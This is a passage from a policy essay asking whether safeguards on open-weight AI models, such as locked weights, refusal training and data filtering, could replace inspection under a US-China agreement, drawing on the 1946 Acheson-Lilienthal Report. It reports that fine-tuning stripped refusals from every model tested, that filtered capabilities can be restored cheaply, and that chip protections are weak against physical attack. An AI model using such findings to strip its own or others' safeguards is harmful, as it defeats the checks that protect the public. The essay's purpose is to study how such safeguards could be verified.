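But somebody still has to decide how long the key lasts. If the licence needs regular renewal, the customer remains dependent on the developer, who can require an updated classifier or cut the customer off. A permanent licence removes that dependence, but also much of the developer's ability to correct mistakes. The customer also has to trust whoever controls the chip's keys. Gekker and colleagues note that in present systems this is usually the hardware manufacturer.

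The most serious limit is weak protection against physical attack. Chip makers designed most of these products for cloud data centres, where guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that manufacturers have kept the cost low partly by giving up resistance to physical attack. That is reasonable if the danger is a dishonest administrator or another customer of the same data centre, but not if the customer is a government that owns the chip and can attack it in a laboratory.

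Gekker and colleagues also warn that present systems were not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. Even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, and a fault in any one can expose the weights. The researchers propose a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store a model and run it entirely inside. It would have no operating system and accept only a few commands, giving attackers fewer ways in. They hope to keep the slowdown below 10 per cent.

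Nobody has built the complete module, and Gekker and colleagues think it is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that developing resistance to physical attacks by states would alone take 18 months to four years. Security hardware that protects cryptographic keys is a partial precedent, but its chips are fairly simple, and the module would have to enclose the equivalent of a full AI processor.

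RAND, a research organisation, has also proposed protecting the building that houses the model. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites meant to keep trained models safe from the most advanced states. This is custody again, and it loses the appeal of a lock that travels with the product, because the recipient would not have the model at home.

Locked weights would probably stay secure for less time than the Xbox One's 12 years. Gaasedelen's attack affects one version of one console, and each owner has to carry it out on their own machine. But weights taken from a single chip would run on any ordinary computer with enough memory, and whoever extracted them could post them for everyone. A locked model sent to many customers therefore stays locked only if every chip resists attack, including the oldest ones, which the maker may no longer be able to repair.

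### Where the precedent misleads

Copy protection is a good guide to safeguards that leave a capability in the weights. A DVD contains the whole film, and a model protected by refusal training or RMU still contains most of the dangerous knowledge. In both cases, an attacker only has to remove the protection, and the product then works as it would without it.

A model trained on well-filtered data is different because it has nothing to unlock. It is more like a film with a scene that the studio never shot. A pirate who copied the film perfectly would still have to make the scene himself. The failure of CSS is therefore little evidence against filtering, although the darknet argument applies again once one person retrains the model and shares it.

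The precedent is too optimistic about the value of delay. By Volckmann's estimate, holding off a crack from the first week until after the sixth reduces the loss from 20 per cent of revenue to 5, so six weeks' protection saves about three-quarters of what piracy would have cost. A dangerous model does not become less dangerous as sales decline. If it could help with an attack for two years before something better replaced it, a six-week lock would cover only

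6 / 104 ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 per cent of that period.

Publishers can also tolerate some theft. DVDs became a large part of the studios' income even though anyone could download DeCSS, because most customers kept buying or renting films. The lock had to stop casual copying by ordinary people, but it didn't matter much if a few experts got past it. A safeguard against catastrophic misuse has to stop those few experts, or anyone who gets the unlocked model from them.

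## Could technical safeguards replace inspection in an international agreement?

A technical safeguard that a few experts can break might still be useful if somebody monitored those experts, and arms-control agreements usually give that job to inspectors. The consultants of 1946 thought inspection of national atomic plants was unworkable, and denaturing was partly a way to reduce how much inspectors had to do. Relying on safeguards in place of inspection is also tempting for AI, because nobody would have to monitor the users of a model that was safe in anyone's hands.

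### Why the consultants distrusted inspection

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues against relying on inspection, starting from the fact that making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve much of the same work. No single checkpoint was reliable enough, so inspectors would have had to control every stage from the ore onwards.

To have any real hope of catching a diversion at one nationally run diffusion plant, an agency would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check the accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find such scrutiny as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able scientists would sign up for the "immense and dreary task".

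Inspectors who only policed would also fall behind the people they policed, because they couldn't look for a device whose working principle they didn't know. The separation plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but the consultants warned that this was "not a law of nature", and gas centrifuges later made it possible to enrich uranium in smaller plants with far less power.

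The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report treated national rivalry as the deeper problem with inspection. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start its own secret programme, and every inspection would openly call a nation's good faith into question.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats inspection as vital, but only after other measures, including denaturing, have made it manageable. Inspectors would need to check the design of a reactor with denatured fuel and visit it occasionally, because a government that seized the fuel would still have years of conspicuous work ahead. James Conant and General Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, worried that the consultants had played down inspection too much.

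Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, describes how Baruch added mandatory inspections and sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its bombs only once the plan was in operation, but the Soviet Union proposed that disarmament come first. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", given the two sides' conflicting interests and growing mistrust, so a better method of denaturing would probably not have saved the talks.

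Soviet leaders kept resisting foreign inspectors for decades. Summerscales says satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling helped ease the deadlock by letting governments watch nuclear activity from a distance. Outsiders can observe less of AI activity this way. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments without anyone's cooperation, and that governments can probably control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry than controlling AI's would cause.

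### A similar bargain for AI

An AI agreement built on the same idea might have four steps:

1. Governments put the training of the most dangerous models under agreed control.
2. An agreed body tests other models and certifies those that are safe to share.
3. Anyone may download a certified model.
4. Inspectors concentrate on the large training sites and leave ordinary users alone.

Safeguards do not make the first step easier. It requires rivals to open their most valuable laboratories, and neither of the two leading governments seems willing. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes President Trump telling a summit in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that both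 Washington and Beijing rejected a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for American laboratories to pace their progress. The first step is at least technically plausible, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre that inspectors could find.

The third step is irreversible, which makes the second much harder. The consultants required that a country such as the United States remain relatively secure if their plan collapsed. The Authority could have stopped leasing fuel to a nation that broke the rules, and the fuel already in that nation's reactors would eventually have run down. A downloaded model keeps working, so certifiers who approved one by mistake could not recall the copies by withdrawing the certificate.

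### What a certificate could prove

A certifier can easily tie a certificate to one file by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from all the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that their copy produces the same code. But fine-tuning the model, even for a harmless purpose, changes the fingerprint, and people download open weights largely to adapt them. A useful certificate therefore has to cover the modified versions others could make from the file.

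The most direct check is to attack the model. Testers who don't work for the developer fine-tune it for harm, as OpenAI did with its own gpt-oss, and measure what they get. TamperBench did this to 21 open-weight models in 2026, and none of them kept its refusals. A future model might do better, but failed attacks are limited evidence. Suppose that 100 attempts all fail. If each attempt had a 3 per cent chance of success, 100 failures in a row would still happen about once in 20 trials:

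0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048.

So the test cannot confidently rule out a success rate of 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attacks are also not random draws, and people will invent new ones after the certifiers have finished.

Another weakness of tests between rival governments is that a tester who found an easy way to restore a dangerous capability might report failure and keep the method for his own government. A laboratory that measures uranium would find it harder to hide a false result, because a second laboratory can measure the same sample and expose it. A second team of AI testers might not find the attack, so the false report could go undetected.

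Auditors could instead examine the training data, which suits filtering, the method that held up best against retraining. They would not need to read everything, because they could cheaply run an agreed filter over the whole collection and see what it catches. But governments would first have to agree on the filter, and a precise list of forbidden material would be useful to anyone planning an attack. Auditors would also need the model's whole training history. Moonshot removed hacking material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model it started from had already learned something about hacking.

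China already gives its own regulators some of this access. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that regulators may inspect the training data, annotation and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public in mainland China. But no independent outside evaluator has a continuing right to be inside the laboratory. Amodei has proposed an evaluator with an employee's access who could follow training as it happens. A foreign government would probably see such an evaluator much as the consultants expected nations to see their 300 inspectors.

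An audit of the data is worthless if the developer trained on something else. To rule this out, a developer could produce technical proof that the declared training took place:

1. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data used in each interval.
2. It deposits fingerprints of these records with the verifier, so that it cannot rewrite them later.
3. The verifier picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved weights and repeats the training with the recorded data.
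4. If the result matches the next saved weights, within the small rounding differences between computers, the interval passes.
5. The last set of saved weights must match the file the developer wants to publish.

This can be expensive. If the verifier repeats a share s of the intervals and the developer has falsified m of them, the chance of missing every false one is about

(1 − s)ᵐ.

If 10 of 1,000 intervals were false, a verifier that repeated 5 per cent of the training would miss them all about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, it would have to repeat about 26 per cent of the training. Few organisations outside the leading companies could afford to do that for a frontier model. The verifier would also handle the weights and the data, which the developer has good reason to keep from a rival.

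Confidential computing might let a protected chip do the checking without revealing the weights to anyone, but the Chinese government might not accept proof that depends on keys held by an American chip maker.

| Method | What it can support | What it can miss | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted restoration | The model withstood these attacks | A better attack, or one the testers kept secret | Researchers do it regularly, and the defences they test usually fail |
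| Data audit | The declared data lacks the forbidden material | Other data, or knowledge from an earlier model | Chinese regulators have legal powers to inspect data. Developers publish few details of their filters |
| Proof of training | The declared data produced these weights | Other training runs | Some of the hardware is on sale, but a full check of a frontier model would be costly |

Proof of training comes closest to what an agreement needs, but it covers only the training run the developer declares. The records would not reveal a second model trained at another site without the filter.

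### When the attacker is a government

A private attacker may struggle to find good data, skilled people or computing, but a government with a weapons programme may already have all of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, the main obstacle to undoing the filtering was assembling the biology text, and computing was cheap. A state laboratory may already have better documents than WMDP's harmless substitutes, so the safeguard might delay it by only a few weeks.

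Governments that cannot train a frontier model would gain the most from downloading one. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help under Atoms for Peace and later built weapons. Those countries still needed reactors, plants and years of work. A government that downloaded a certified model would need much less to restore its dangerous capabilities. The restored model would only be a tool for making weapons, however, and the government would still have to build them.

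The safeguard would therefore protect mainly against small groups. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), an argument for American action on open-weight models, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993. The cult had money and motivation but used the wrong strain of the bacterium. A capable model might have corrected that mistake, though filtering might have prevented it from doing so. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a group would still face practical problems even with good advice.

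This protection can survive a government restoring a model in secret, because that government has little reason to give the result to a cult, but it ends if somebody posts a restored copy online. The United States and China could reasonably want to prevent such a release even if each assumes that the other's army can remove any safeguard. An agreement to prevent it would protect its members from third parties, whereas the consultants of 1946 wanted to protect nations from each other.

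### Models made without the safeguard

Denaturing depended on the Authority's monopoly on separation plants. An AI agreement would have to control two kinds of dangerous work: training a capable model without the safeguard, and removing the safeguard from a certified model.

The first would require inspectors at every site in the world that could train such a model. A country outside the agreement could ruin it by publishing an unfiltered model of similar ability. Even with a perfect safeguard, the training sites would still need inspection, but the universities, hospitals and companies that use the certified models might not, much as denaturing was meant to spare small research reactors from inspection.

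They would escape inspection only if removing the safeguard took so much computing that inspectors would notice. Let R be the computing needed for restoration and V the smallest training run that inspectors can detect. Users can go unwatched if R is larger than V. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attack used one token for every 1,800 in the original training. If that ratio held for a filtered model trained with 10²⁶ operations, restoration would take

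10²⁶ / 1,800 ≈ 5.6 × 10²² operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A restoration run would use about 1/180 of that amount. Nobody knows whether the ratio of restoration compute to original training compute is the same for large models, but it would have to be about 180 times higher before inspectors could ignore everything below the EU threshold.

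Inspectors could lower their threshold, but they would then have to examine a lot of ordinary commercial work. A company that fine-tunes a model on contracts and a laboratory that fine-tunes it on virology may use the same chips for the same number of hours, so inspectors would have to find out what each was teaching the model and why. Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an unauthorised uranium mine would have been a danger signal in itself. Fine-tuning cannot be such a signal, because it is legal, common and one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

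With present methods, certification would not let inspectors stop watching users. It could do so only if restoring a capability cost nearly as much as training a new model, and with filtering it costs far less.

### What governments allow now

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its 2024 AI Act excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses a systemic risk. Developers of large open models that pose such a risk have the same duties to assess and reduce risks as developers of closed ones. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on a model, because they can hardly monitor it after publishing it. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how much fine-tuning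 a safeguard must withstand.

As of July 2025, the United States had no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models, and a White House adviser had spoken in favour of American leadership in them. Its recent action against the Chinese developer DeepSeek concerned government purchasing. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites an October 27 notice from the US Department of Energy. According to the notice, the Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, partly for data security reasons. Microsoft had already made DeepSeek's R1 model available to its customers.

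China promotes open models abroad. The Daily Jagran reports that Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, and warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". Beijing also has commercial and diplomatic reasons for this policy. According to the Trivium China Podcast, about 70 per cent of the altered models on Hugging Face started from Chinese ones.

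Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's position on open releases. Based on China's conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic, she would expect it to close itself off rather than share what had happened. If China limited model exports in response, there would be fewer open models, but inspectors would have no more access than before.

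Wider international statements have not settled the question. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the February 2025 Paris AI summit declaration endorsed open-source AI without distinguishing the most advanced models from the rest. The declaration had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign.

### The dispute over certification

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan and colleagues) proposes a tiered system in which developers publish more capable models only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. Of the current positions, this is the closest to certification. It would stop the least careful company from setting the standard for everyone, provided that every country with a capable developer joined. It also needs a test that some useful model can pass, and no useful model can yet pass a test of resistance to determined tampering.

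Others want governments to prepare limits on open weights now. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out four levels of American intervention to address the risk that Chinese models could help someone build a biological weapon. Three of them would apply only if the US government found the risk unacceptable, for example after standard tests. Its author would prefer safeguards robust enough to make the measures unnecessary. Such limits might discourage American companies from hosting a dangerous model, but they would not remove copies from private computers or stop a small group from obtaining one abroad.

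The third position is that certification would protect the lead of the countries that already have the best AI. The Soviet Union similarly saw the Baruch Plan as an American attempt to stay dominant, according to Summerscales, and later said much the same about Atoms for Peace. China Daily, a state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's proposal to pace AI as a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem.

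The four-step bargain is open to this objection because the strongest models would stay with the few countries able to train them, and everyone else would get what those countries' experts had judged harmless. The consultants' 1946 plan partly answered the objection, since it would have required the United States to hand its own dangerous plants to the Authority. An AI agreement could do the same by handing the strongest models to an international body, but no leading country has shown any sign of agreeing. Unless the leading countries give up something similar, other governments have good reason to prefer an uncertified model that they can download today.

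### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold what Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Specialists expected little from it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo suggested that the two governments might notify each other when an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Even this would require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share.

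Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly broader agenda on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep humans in command, and set up the channel for serious incidents. He did not list open weights, although any certificate would have to start with shared testing methods.

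Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither account mentions an agreement on open weights.

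Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (November 24, 2026) proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Once an open-weight model is released, no rule can reach every copy.
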